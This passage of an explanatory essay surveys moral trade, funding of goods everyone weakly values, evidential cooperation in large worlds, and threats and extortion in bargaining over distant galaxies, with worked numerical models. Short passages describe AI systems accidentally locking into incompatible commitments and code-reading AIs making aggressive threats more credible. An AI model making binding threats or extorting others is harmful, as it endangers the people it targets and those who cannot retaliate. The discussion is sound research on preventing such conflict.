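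The loss can be moderate. If each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible rules allow a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. This blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable, so people still get 84% of the possible gains.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a trade would benefit both sides. In the main galaxy example, both groups would gain if the minority swapped its hundredth of the near galaxy for one distant galaxy, and they would still accept this swap if each had misjudged the other's limit by a factor of ten. They might argue for a long time over the other 988 distant galaxies, but they have no reason to give up on a deal. Trades between groups with linear values are more at risk. When a hybrid good might be worth slightly more or slightly less than what each group would create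 alone, either group could lose the deal by exaggerating how much it would sacrifice.

### Evidence from voters and donors

Moral trade between strangers has a short and rather discouraging history. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched voters in different states to swap votes. Suppose one voter preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore, another preferred Gore to Nader, and both preferred either to George W. Bush. If the Nader supporter lived in a closely contested state and the Gore supporter lived in a safe one, they could each vote for the other's favourite. Gore would then gain a vote where it might change the result, and Nader would still get a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding.

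Ord reports that thousands of people posted offers. Some operators closed their sites because they feared prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that honest vote-swapping without payment was protected speech. Neither Nader Trader nor VotePair was still running when Ord wrote in 2015.

A company called Repledge tried to do the same for donations. Supporters of two opposing candidates would pledge money, and Repledge would send the matching amounts from each side to charity. *AO 2015-08* (2015), a summary of a Federal Election Commission ruling, gives an example. If supporters pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, charities receive $1,400, the first candidate receives $300, and the second receives nothing.

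Rebecca and Christopher are each tempted to cheat on their deal, whatever the other does. Suppose a dollar for Rebecca's side is worth 1 to her, a dollar for Christopher's side −1, and a dollar for Oxfam 0.4. Compared with both donating as planned, she gains 800 if both keep the deal, gains 1,400 if she secretly gives her $1,000 to her own side while he keeps his promise, and loses 600 if only he cheats. Repledge would have solved this problem, because it placed a hold on donors' credit cards and decided where the money went only after it had matched the pledges.

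The commission split 3–3 on the company's first request for approval, according to its second request (Repledge, 2015). The commission approved the plan in November 2015, but Pelc reports that a lack of funds kept the platform from ever running. Its founder put the cost at about $2 million, mostly for a system to process credit cards.

Tomasik suggests other reasons why opposing charities don't agree to stop spending against each other. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or refuse to admit that the other side gets more from a dollar. Some charities do work that their opponents' spending doesn't offset, such as Planned Parenthood's medical services. Some people may donate mainly to show which side they are on, and an agreed gift to Oxfam wouldn't show that.

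Pelc asked Americans whether they would accept such deals. In the first of two survey experiments in 2024, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposite cause. They could agree to give both sums to a charity they had chosen, such as a children's hospital. Of those whose cause was a political party, 86.2% accepted, as did 73% of those whose cause was one side of the abortion debate.

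The second experiment ran in the last days of the presidential campaign with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. The alternative, the conservation of public parks, was less appealing, but 83% still accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. Whether the other person was a moderate or a strong partisan made no significant difference.

These numbers show that most people don't find the idea repugnant, but they probably overstate how many would trade. No money changed hands, and many respondents may never have given to either cause. The people most likely to donate are those with strong views, who were less willing to trade.

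### Moral distaste

Pelc also asked what might make people hesitate. For party donations, 27% chose distrust of the other person, and 18% chose a moral objection, either that people shouldn't make deals over beliefs or that this deal would betray their own. For abortion, 23% chose distrust and 29% a moral objection. Better enforcement would reassure people who fear cheating, but it wouldn't help with the moral objections, which were more common for abortion, the more divisive issue.

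Familiar examples may not help either. Pelc found that telling some respondents that members of Congress trade votes made them less willing to trade, despite expecting the example to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge acts by duties and principles, and disappeared among those who judge by consequences.

People's willingness to trade also depends on the form of payment. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, while offering a concession on another sacred value can make them more willing. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) finds that support for policies on contested markets depends partly on whether institutions can separate what people are paid from who gets the goods. In the galaxy example, members of the majority might refuse to sell distant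 space for a use they think wicked, even if they have little desire for the space themselves. They might agree more readily if the utilitarians promised to protect something they hold sacred.

### What advanced AI would change

Forethought predicts that superintelligence would make bargaining easy, which seems right, since people could have enormous numbers of AI delegates looking for deals. This matters most for hybrid goods, because someone has to discover them, whereas the swap of near space for distant space is already obvious.

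Binding contracts are harder across cosmic distances. Tomasik considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. A message from the edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre, and a reply takes just as long, so even a trillion years allows only about 10,000 exchanges. Inspectors could travel to distant galaxies, but the inhabitants might destroy them and deny it.

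The deal would be easier to make before anyone leaves. Forethought mostly considers early deals of this kind, in which people trade claims and options on resources that nobody has reached yet. Tomasik suggests that the parties could each take a region, or send the same agreed mixture of projects everywhere, which would stop anyone from cheating by settling more than their share. Both plans depend on minds that keep their goals for billions of years while they learn and change. As a safeguard, each galaxy could contain enough members of every faction to keep the others in check.

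Intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem of private information, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem holds even when people calculate perfectly. AI could help if it let people prove what they want, for example by letting others inspect their delegates. A buyer willing to pay a high price would prefer to keep that secret. But buyers with lower limits would be glad to prove them, so a buyer's refusal would suggest that she could pay more.

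The power to make unbreakable commitments could also prevent deals. If the majority and the minority each commit to rejecting any deal that gives them fewer than 600 of the 999 distant galaxies, they can't agree, even though hundreds of possible deals would have benefited both. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. The power to make such commitments would also make extortion easier, and it wouldn't by itself stop free-riding in deals with many contributors.

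Advanced AI would also change what people want to trade. With equally good advice, investors would disagree less about the future, which removes one common reason to trade. If AI also makes people so rich that only their linear wants remain unsatisfied, the easiest bargains will disappear just as AI makes deals easier to negotiate. Forethought sees a further advantage in making deals early, because people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. They may be more willing to commit to a widely accepted way of deciding now than after they learn what they would lose by it.

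## Check whether goods that everyone values a little get paid for

The trades discussed so far have been between groups that want different things. But people whose strongest desires differ completely may still share a weaker one, such as a desire to end poverty. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought suggests poverty relief, animal welfare, scientific inquiry and protection against extinction as examples. Most of these also benefit some of the people who pay for them. But the owner of a galaxy she will never visit gains little from it personally, so shared moral aims could matter more in decisions about distant space than they do in politics today.

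### Why nobody pays alone

Forethought traces the problem to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that poverty distressed him and that he benefited just as much from its relief if someone else paid for it. Everyone might therefore be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Harold Hochman and James Rodgers developed the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), and Christiano gave it its current name in *Moral public goods* (2020).

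Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he doesn't donate. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to him as the dollar he loses, so he votes for the tax. If welfare is logarithmic in income and the revenue is redistributed equally, each noble would prefer any income tax up to about 90% to no tax, and would like one of about 45% best.

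Ordinary trade doesn't solve this. The majority could keep its distant galaxies until the minority paid for them, but nobody can withhold the end of poverty from one noble who won't pay for it. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because only ships that used the harbour got the full benefit, but there is no way to charge someone for being glad that a distant civilisation is happy.

In Forethought's simplest example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulated copies of himself ("self-sims") 1,000 times as much as "consensium", whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Without an agreement, they all make self-sims. If they all made consensium instead, the million galaxies of it would be worth as much to each owner as a thousand galaxies of self-sims. Few hybrid goods could match that, while consensium only has to be worth a little to everyone. But an owner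 who alone broke the agreement would do slightly better, getting the equivalent of 1,000.999 galaxies of self-sims instead of 1,000.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

A fuller version of the model uses the formula from the discussion of willingness to pay, with one more term. There are 10 billion people, $100 trillion of wealth, and three goods that each cost $1 a unit. Each person's utility is

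√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is her own spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is her own spending on self-sims, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium.

A dictator who owns everything never buys consensium, because a dollar spent on it gives him far less value than a dollar spent on self-sims. As in the earlier two-good example, he spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims.

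If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims. Together they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on self-sims.

Now suppose they can make an agreement that binds everyone. A dollar from each person puts $10 billion into consensium, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, so nobody buys self-sims. It is also more than a dollar of basics adds after the first $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

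| | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Utility of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The agreement nearly doubles everyone's utility, but someone who kept her $10,000 while all the others paid would get 755.

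With *N* people taking part, a dollar from each adds *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each person's utility. This exceeds 0.025 only if *N* is more than 5 billion, which is also how many times more each person values self-sims than consensium. A world of 4.9 billion coordinated people would therefore buy no consensium, while a world of 5.1 billion would spend about 98% of its wealth on it. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible, but these are guesses. If the true ratio were a trillion, the model would have far too few people to make consensium worth buying.

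The coordinated outcome doesn't fit well with the claim that resources go to whoever values them most. Each person values a dollar's worth of consensium at only a five-billionth of a dollar, so no single bidder would buy it. But all 10 billion people together would pay $2 for it. If they can coordinate, resources go to a good that is nobody's top priority. What people all weakly want may then matter more than how altruistic they are.

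### Taxes and social pressure

Governments fund most public goods today by making people contribute. Christiano thinks this compulsion is essential to feeding the hungry. He rejects the libertarian David Friedman's view that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes. Taxes have drawbacks, since some people have to pay for goods they don't care about, while the goods a minority cares about most may get no funding. Forethought still thinks moral public goods are most likely to get funding where many people share power and a government can tax them for the goods they vote for.

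A tax only prevents free-riding among the people who pay it. Suppose voters in every rich country care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Christiano suggests that each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although all the voters would prefer a treaty under which every country sent 50%. Millions of independent star systems with no common tax would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

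A comment on his essay asks why, if people really want to end world poverty, countries have put so much less effort into coordinating on foreign aid than on pollution or arms control. The commenter later admits to having forgotten the World Bank. Another comment suggests that donors mainly want to see themselves as good people. Only those who give get that satisfaction, so if that is all people want, they gain nothing from a deal in which everyone pays.

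Milton Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in small communities but would be much less effective in large, impersonal ones. Forethought agrees and guesses that social pressure works best in groups of up to a few hundred or a few thousand people. It may also serve arbitrary goals, and a community can't easily renegotiate a norm that demands too much or punishes too harshly.

### Contracts that depend on enough signatures

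Forethought initially hoped that superintelligence would make voluntary contracts work here too. In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal ends the deal. But one person's mistake would also end it, so if each of 10 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of mistakenly failing to sign, the contract would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts.

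Suppose instead that 90% is enough. In one example, 1,000 people each value consensium 1% as much as self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and the $900 of consensium is worth $9 to everyone. A woman deciding whether to sign makes a difference only if exactly 899 others do, in which case she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, she pays $1 for nothing. She is indifferent when

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign).

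This happens when each person signs with about 89.5% probability. The contract then goes through only about a third of the time, though it would give each person $9 of value for $1.

Larger groups do better if their members value consensium as much as people in smaller groups do, because the benefit grows faster than the chance of casting the deciding signature shrinks. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, success would be worth $900 to each of them, but one signature would decide the result at most about once in 7,500 times. Forethought puts the chance of success in this case at 0.001%, but solving its equation gives about 0.1%.

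In the main model, which has 10 billion people, a successful contract would give each person only $1.80 of value for $1. By the same equation, each would sign with a probability of about 80%, so the share who sign would essentially never reach 90%. The $99 trillion for consensium therefore depends on taxes or a better kind of contract.

Some variations help only a little. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small sum if the deal fails, but people may still not sign, hoping it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary scheme within certain one-shot classes can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has paid so far, might do better, but Forethought has explored them less.

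Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expects such a contract could alter his mind to stop caring about consensium. The contract's designer would predict his refusal and leave him out, and the others would pay for what he originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign. The designer could promise to include everyone who had ever cared, so that anyone who changed his values would make the deal fail. But this works only if the designer can check people's past values and makes the promise before anyone's values change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, MacAskill said this problem seems like a reason to have an authority that can enforce rules people have voted for.

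### When coordination doesn't help

The share of all resources that goes to consensus goods depends on people's wants. The table shows this share under four assumptions about them.

| Wants | Dictator | Uncoordinated | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model, 10 billion people | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square-root for both kinds of good, 10,000 people | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| A fixed 1% for consensus goods | 1% | 1% | 1% |
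| Capped personal wants, 10,000 people | 99.99% | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is spending on herself. Dividing resources among people who can't coordinate makes things much worse than under a dictator, because a dictator's personal wants are satisfied sooner. If people can coordinate, their matching contributions more than make up for this. In the third row, people give a fixed share of their income, as many donors seem to do today, so they don't change how much they give when an agreement makes consensus goods cheaper.

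In the last row, there are 15,000 units in total, and each person wants only one for herself. She values a unit of the consensus good at only 0.00001, so even with 10,000 people matching her, she satisfies her own want first. The dictator keeps one unit for himself and spends the other 14,999 on the consensus good. This exception matters little in a very rich society, because with 15 million units the coordinated people would also spend more than 99.9% on consensus goods.

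People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of self-sims at 1, a unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If she coordinates with a billion fellow nationalists, each unit she gives adds 10 million to her utility. Coordinating with all 10 billion people on consensium would add only 1 million. If everyone belonged to a nation like hers, ten national projects would fill the galaxies and consensium would get nothing. Each person would still be far better off than if everyone spent everything on self-sims. But the good that gets funded is the one with the highest number of supporters multiplied by how much each values it, which may not be the most widely valued good.

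### Cooperating with people one cannot reach

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might avoid free-riding without a government. In ECL, agents cooperate with distant agents they cannot contact, because each agent's own choice is evidence of how similar agents choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) introduces the idea with a game for 20 people who know that they think alike but cannot communicate. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the player herself $5, whatever the others do. If all 20 defect, they get $5 each, and if all cooperate, they get $38 each. If she thinks enough like the others, her choice to cooperate is evidence that they will too. Cooperating is worthwhile if this evidence raises the probability that each of them cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points, because 13% of $38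 is about $5.

The universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, and may contain huge numbers of agents facing similar choices. Suppose Bruno wants to fill space with copies of himself but also cares slightly about consensium. If he moves a dollar from copies to consensium, he has reason to think that similar people elsewhere have done the same. He values their consensium but not their copies of themselves. If he values copies of himself 5 billion times as much as consensium, and nobody elsewhere wants copies of Bruno, moving the dollar is worthwhile by his values only if there are more than 5 billion perfectly correlated agents with similar resources. If his choice raises each agent's probability of giving by only one percentage point, there must be more than 500 billion.

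Forethought thinks each dollar Bruno moves to consensium might correspond to more than $10³⁰ moved to it across all existing universes. Bruno can't free-ride, because if he keeps his dollar, he should expect people like him to keep theirs. Even a dictator has counterparts elsewhere, so this kind of cooperation would depend much less on how many people share power on Earth.

### Objections to ECL

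Under causal decision theory, which has many academic supporters, people should judge a choice only by its effects. Bruno's dollar has no effect on distant agents, so he should keep it. Under evidential decision theory, he should also consider what he can infer from his choice about other people's choices.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) includes an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that counts against the causal theory. A sentence on a slip of paper says that the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays you $10 if the sentence is true and costs you $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays you $1 if it is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $9 either way, and you can't change the past. But if you take Bet 1, the sentence is false and you lose $1, while if you take Bet 2, it is true and you win $1.

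The evidential theory also faces a difficult case. If some condition caused both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, the theory seems to advise against smoking merely to avoid the bad news. Its defenders reply that the smoker already has the news once she notices the desire. MacAskill and others argue that people unsure between the two theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because far more is at stake if it is right. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with such wagers when someone finds the evidential theory absurd, but they think nobody should be that confident in the causal theory.

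Someone who accepts the evidential theory still has to work out who is similar to her. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model in which agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with the choices of those who share their values than with the choices of those who don't. If so, Bruno's choice might give him evidence mostly about what other people who want copies of Bruno will choose, and he would have little reason to compromise. This objection is weaker if Bruno cares only about copies he makes himself, because then nobody elsewhere shares that want. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* objects that whatever makes agents choose alike may also shape their values, so the people whose choices correlate with Bruno's may not be typical of everyone who cooperates in this way.

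Knowledge can also weaken the correlation. If a distant superintelligence already knows what Bruno did, its own choice no longer gives it evidence about his. Agents with different options may also disagree about what counts as cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred mention unpublished work arguing that this last problem makes ECL irrelevant, but they are more hopeful, because many agents might find it natural to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone who cooperates.

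Oesterheld's own estimate of the gain, which Nguyen and Aldred report, is far lower than 10³⁰. He thinks acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as multiplying his own resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 10³⁰ measures spending on consensium rather than how much anyone values it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the idea makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't put much weight on an argument he and his friends had thought of in the pub a couple of months earlier. He also worries that the goods most civilisations agree on might be survival, growth and knowledge, which he suspects are valuable only as means to something else.

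### Trade between universes

People might also gain by trading influence in one universe for influence in another, which could leave total utilitarians with fewer galaxies in ours. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Dai considers deals between universes of different sizes. Suppose people think they are equally likely to live in a universe with one galaxy or one with 1,000. One group values galaxies in proportion to their number, and the other in proportion to the square root of their number. Each group owns half of whichever universe turns out to be real.

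The linear group could offer its half of the small universe for one extra galaxy in the large one. Its expected holdings would rise from 250.25 galaxies to 250.5. The other group's expected value would rise from about 11.5 to 11.7, because an extra half-galaxy is worth much more to it when it has almost nothing. Both groups should accept this trade. The linear group would then own nothing if the universe turns out to be small.

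Nobody made such a deal before learning about our universe. According to Dai's summary of the earlier argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), a total utilitarian should act as if she had made one. Dai grants that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject this argument. If she accepted it, she would give up galaxies here for the sake of richer universes that she can't observe and that may not exist.

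Universes could also specialise, as countries do. Suppose a unit of resources makes one happy life or ten works of art here, and ten happy lives or one work of art in another universe. If the owners here want happy lives and the owners there want art, each side gets ten times as much of what it wants by making what the other wants. How our galaxies are used would then depend on what our universe is good at producing, and possibly on the values of people in other universes.

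This kind of exchange usually requires more than the correlation that ECL relies on. Each side helps only if the other does, so each has to predict the other's behaviour, perhaps by simulating it in detail. A civilisation that used its galaxies to satisfy strangers' values might be outcompeted by neighbours who kept theirs. Dai also points out that no experiment could reveal a mistake in reasoning about other universes, so a civilisation could waste everything it owned without finding out.

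## Check what threats would do to the outcome

People can bargain by offering something the other side wants or by threatening to do something it dreads. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would then use in ways he considers worthless. If such threats work, people could lose resources because they care so much about something.

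### Telling a threat from an offer

Once Alice has committed to her threat, she and Bob both prefer payment to mistreatment. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion possible, points out that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure in this respect. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would have happened without the other party. Forethought argues that whatever Bob chooses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had "never been in the picture". Someone who trades a distant galaxy for part of a nearby one doesn't think the world is worse because the buyer exists.

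This comparison is too broad on its own. Victoria, the vegetarian, might also wish that Paul had never existed, because he eats meat, but his offer to stop in return for her donations is not a threat. It also helps to ask what Paul and Alice would each do if the person they want something from didn't exist. Paul would still eat meat, but Alice would leave the animals alone. If Paul began ordering steaks he didn't want so that Victoria would pay him to stop, he would be making a threat, even if she paid the same amount as before.

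Some cases remain unclear. A law that punishes people for ignoring someone in an emergency threatens an egoist who would otherwise walk past. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says this is technically extortion, but adds that most people have reason to support the law because they benefit from it.

The choice of baseline also affects how much each side gets from a bargain. Carlsmith explains on his blog, Hands and Cities, that the philosopher David Gauthier thought bargainers should not start from a "threat point", where everyone tries to harm everyone else as much as possible. In Gauthier's theory, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been with no interaction, unless they must to avoid becoming worse off themselves. This is a reasonable moral rule, but Alice will follow it only if she accepts it or someone enforces it.

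### Why caring more makes someone a better target

Suppose Alice and Bob own 100 galaxies each, and each values galaxies linearly. Alice could devote ten of her galaxies to mistreating animals, which Bob would mind as much as losing 60 galaxies. If she can commit to doing this unless he gives her some of his galaxies, Nash bargaining starts from an outcome worth 90 to her and 40 to him. Compared with that outcome, a deal in which Bob gives her *x* galaxies leaves her better off by 10 + *x* and him by 60 − *x*. The product of these gains is greatest at *x* = 25, so he gives her 25 galaxies. In general, he gives her half the difference between the harm the threat would do to him and what she would lose by carrying it out.

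| How much Bob minds the harm, in galaxies | Bob pays | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 60 | 25 | 75 |
| 180 | 85 | 15 |

The animals are no better off than if Alice had never thought of them, and the more Bob cares about them, the more galaxies he loses. The outcome is also Pareto efficient, so an efficient bargain can move resources away from the person who cares most.

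Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They would then give up resources when threatened without gaining any by making threats of their own, and could lose most of what they have even if nobody carried out a threat.

People with unusual concerns are especially vulnerable to threats. A threat against something that many powerful people value gives all of them a reason to retaliate, but a minority whose concern nobody else shares has to defend itself alone. The total utilitarians in the galaxy example could buy distant space cheaply because their values were so different from the majority's, but that difference could also make them easy to extort.

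### Why anyone would carry out a threat

If Bob refuses, Alice has to spend ten galaxies on something she doesn't want. Both would have been better off settling, so it isn't obvious why rational people would ever fail to.

Political scientists have asked the same question about war. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war between rational states must show what stopped them from finding such a division. He finds two explanations convincing. States may have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they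 may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He is less convinced that states fight because some prizes can't be divided, since they can usually add side payments or take turns.

Private information can lead Alice to choose a demand that she knows Bob may refuse. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to mind the harm as much as losing 30 galaxies or as much as losing 90. If he believes her threat, he will meet any demand below the harm. If she demands just under 30, she gets about 30 for certain. If she demands just under 90, she gets about 90 half the time and loses ten the other half, an average of about 40. So she makes the larger demand, and half the time she has to carry out the threat. Asking Bob how much he minds doesn't help, because he will claim to mind less than he does.

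Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that explanations of this kind often account poorly for prolonged wars. After Bob has endured the harm for years, Alice should know fairly well how much he minds. For a threat that could fill a galaxy with misery for billions of years, the more worrying explanation is that people have bound themselves to carry it out and can't stop.

A threat isn't credible without commitment. Once Bob has refused Alice's demand, she gains nothing by carrying out her threat, and he knows this. MacAskill's summary warns that groups might therefore change their own values or make binding commitments to produce things that others regard as bad. Two sides may then end up with incompatible commitments, like the groups that each insisted on 600 of the 999 distant galaxies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems,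 points out that AIs could make incompatible commitments by accident if neither can verify the other's commitment until after making its own. An AI could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but its rival might then demand more.

Too little power to commit is also dangerous. If Alice can't credibly promise to leave Bob alone after he gives in, he may refuse a demand he would have met if doing so ended the matter for good. Binding contracts would let her make that promise, but they would also make her original threat more believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise notes that if AIs could read each other's code, both cooperative and aggressive commitments might become more credible.

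Reputation gives people another reason to carry out threats. Suppose Alice plans to threaten 20 other people for 30 galaxies each. If punishing Bob raises the chance that each of them gives in by two percentage points, she gains 12 galaxies on average and uses up ten. But punishing him also shows everyone that she is a dangerous partner, so she may lose future trades. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that these effects on reputation usually hurt the threatener, but describes this as far from clear.

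Threats can do more harm when more people are involved. If several people compete by making ever larger threats against the same target, the target can't satisfy them all. If Alice threatens ten people who share Bob's concern, each may refuse in the hope that the others will give in. Both situations make giving in less attractive, which might discourage threats, but any threats that people do make are more likely to end in harm.

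### How much executed threats could cost

An executed threat spends resources on making things worse by the victim's standards. Let *t* be the share of all resources that goes to executed threats, and let *k* be the number of units of good that one unit of resources spent on harm cancels. If people use everything else as well as possible, the net value of the future is

(1 − *t*) − *kt*

where 1 is the value of using all resources well. With *t* at 1% and *k* at 1, the future keeps 98% of its possible value. With *t* at 1% and *k* at 99, it is worth nothing.

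| Share spent on executed threats | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 99 | *k* = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0 | −9 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | −9 | −99 |

The expected value depends only on the average of *t*, so a 1% chance that threats consume everything is as bad as losing 1% for certain.

Forethought gives several reasons why *k* might be large. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, and some put a limit on how good things can get but not on how bad. Harm might also take fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for it. These reasons are strongest for threateners who look for the most harm per unit of resources. But in the example with private information, Alice carries out her threat only against the version of Bob who minds less, so her ten galaxies do 30 galaxies' worth of harm instead of 90.

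The formula uses an optimistic value for the rest of the resources. Suppose a total utilitarian ends up with 1% of all galaxies and thinks other people's uses of the rest are worthless. The good part of the future is then worth about 0.01 to her, and spending 1% of resources on executed threats cancels it even if *k* is only 1. If people with her values gain little from trade, a small amount of harm is enough to outweigh that gain.

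If *k* were 99, reducing *t* from 1% to 0.5% would raise the value of the future from zero to half its maximum. Almost any precaution that achieved this using less than half of all resources would be worth taking. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if they have to give up a lot to do so.

Nobody has a good estimate of *t*. Forethought says very little has been written publicly about threats, partly because researchers are reluctant to share what they find when learning about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject deeply. The arithmetic shows that a small *t* could matter enormously, but it doesn't show that *t* will be as high as 1%, or even 0.001%.

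### Refusing to give in

The obvious remedy is never to give in to threats. If Alice predicts that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him. The US government, for example, has a public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands.

Refusing to give in to threats is better for Bob only if it deters enough people. Suppose 100 people could each make the same threat, and Bob would give up 25 galaxies each time to avoid harm worth 60. Giving in to all of them would take 2,500 galaxies, if he had that many. Refusing would leave him with harm worth 300 if five of them went ahead anyway, and 3,000 if 50 did. So he does better by refusing only if that deters more than about 58 of the 100. Other people who care about the animals may also object to a policy that leaves the animals unprotected whenever deterrence fails.

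Better prediction doesn't determine who wins. If Alice and Bob could simulate each other perfectly, Alice might give up because she sees that Bob won't pay, or Bob might pay because he sees that Alice is certain to go ahead with her threat. Being harder to predict can also be a disadvantage. If Alice can predict Bob but he can't predict her, he can commit to refusing and know that she will see it, while she can't show him any commitment of her own.

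Bob could also threaten to retaliate. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money, 20 times as much. Bob then gets a button that destroys $2,000 of hers and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it, her attack costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (assuming he can go into debt), only 4.4 times as much. This gives Alice more reason not to attack, but Bob loses more if she attacks anyway, and other people may not be able to tell whether he is preparing to retaliate or to make threats himself.

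Evidential reasoning might restrain some threateners. As in ECL, if someone decides to extort others, her decision is evidence that similar agents will do the same, including agents who could extort her. This gives her a reason to hold back, but only a weak one if she is confident that nobody can threaten her. She would have a stronger reason if she follows the policy she would have chosen before knowing whether she would make threats or receive them.

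### Surrogate goals

People could make threats harmless instead of trying to stop them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* imagines someone who fears death threats and gives herself a new aim, to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she minds the sphere at least as much as death, an extortionist can threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. The idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

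Bob could do the same by coming to care as much about Alice wasting ten galaxies as about her using them to hurt animals. In the formula, this reduces *k* to 0 for any threat she redirects. If every threatener redirected their threats, a future that spent 1% of its resources on executed threats would keep 99% of its value, however much people dreaded the original harm.

This doesn't stop extortion, because Bob still loses 25 galaxies when he gives in. Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive as before. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting it by targeting their original goal. If it made them more attractive, threateners would gain even more resources.

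Getting this balance right is difficult when people have private information. If Alice knows that hurting animals is easier for her than wasting galaxies, but Bob doesn't, she will keep threatening the animals. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate goal a slightly better target to allow for such cases, but this weakens Bob's bargaining position. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the problem, assuming that only the threatener knows how hard each kind of threat would be for her to carry out.

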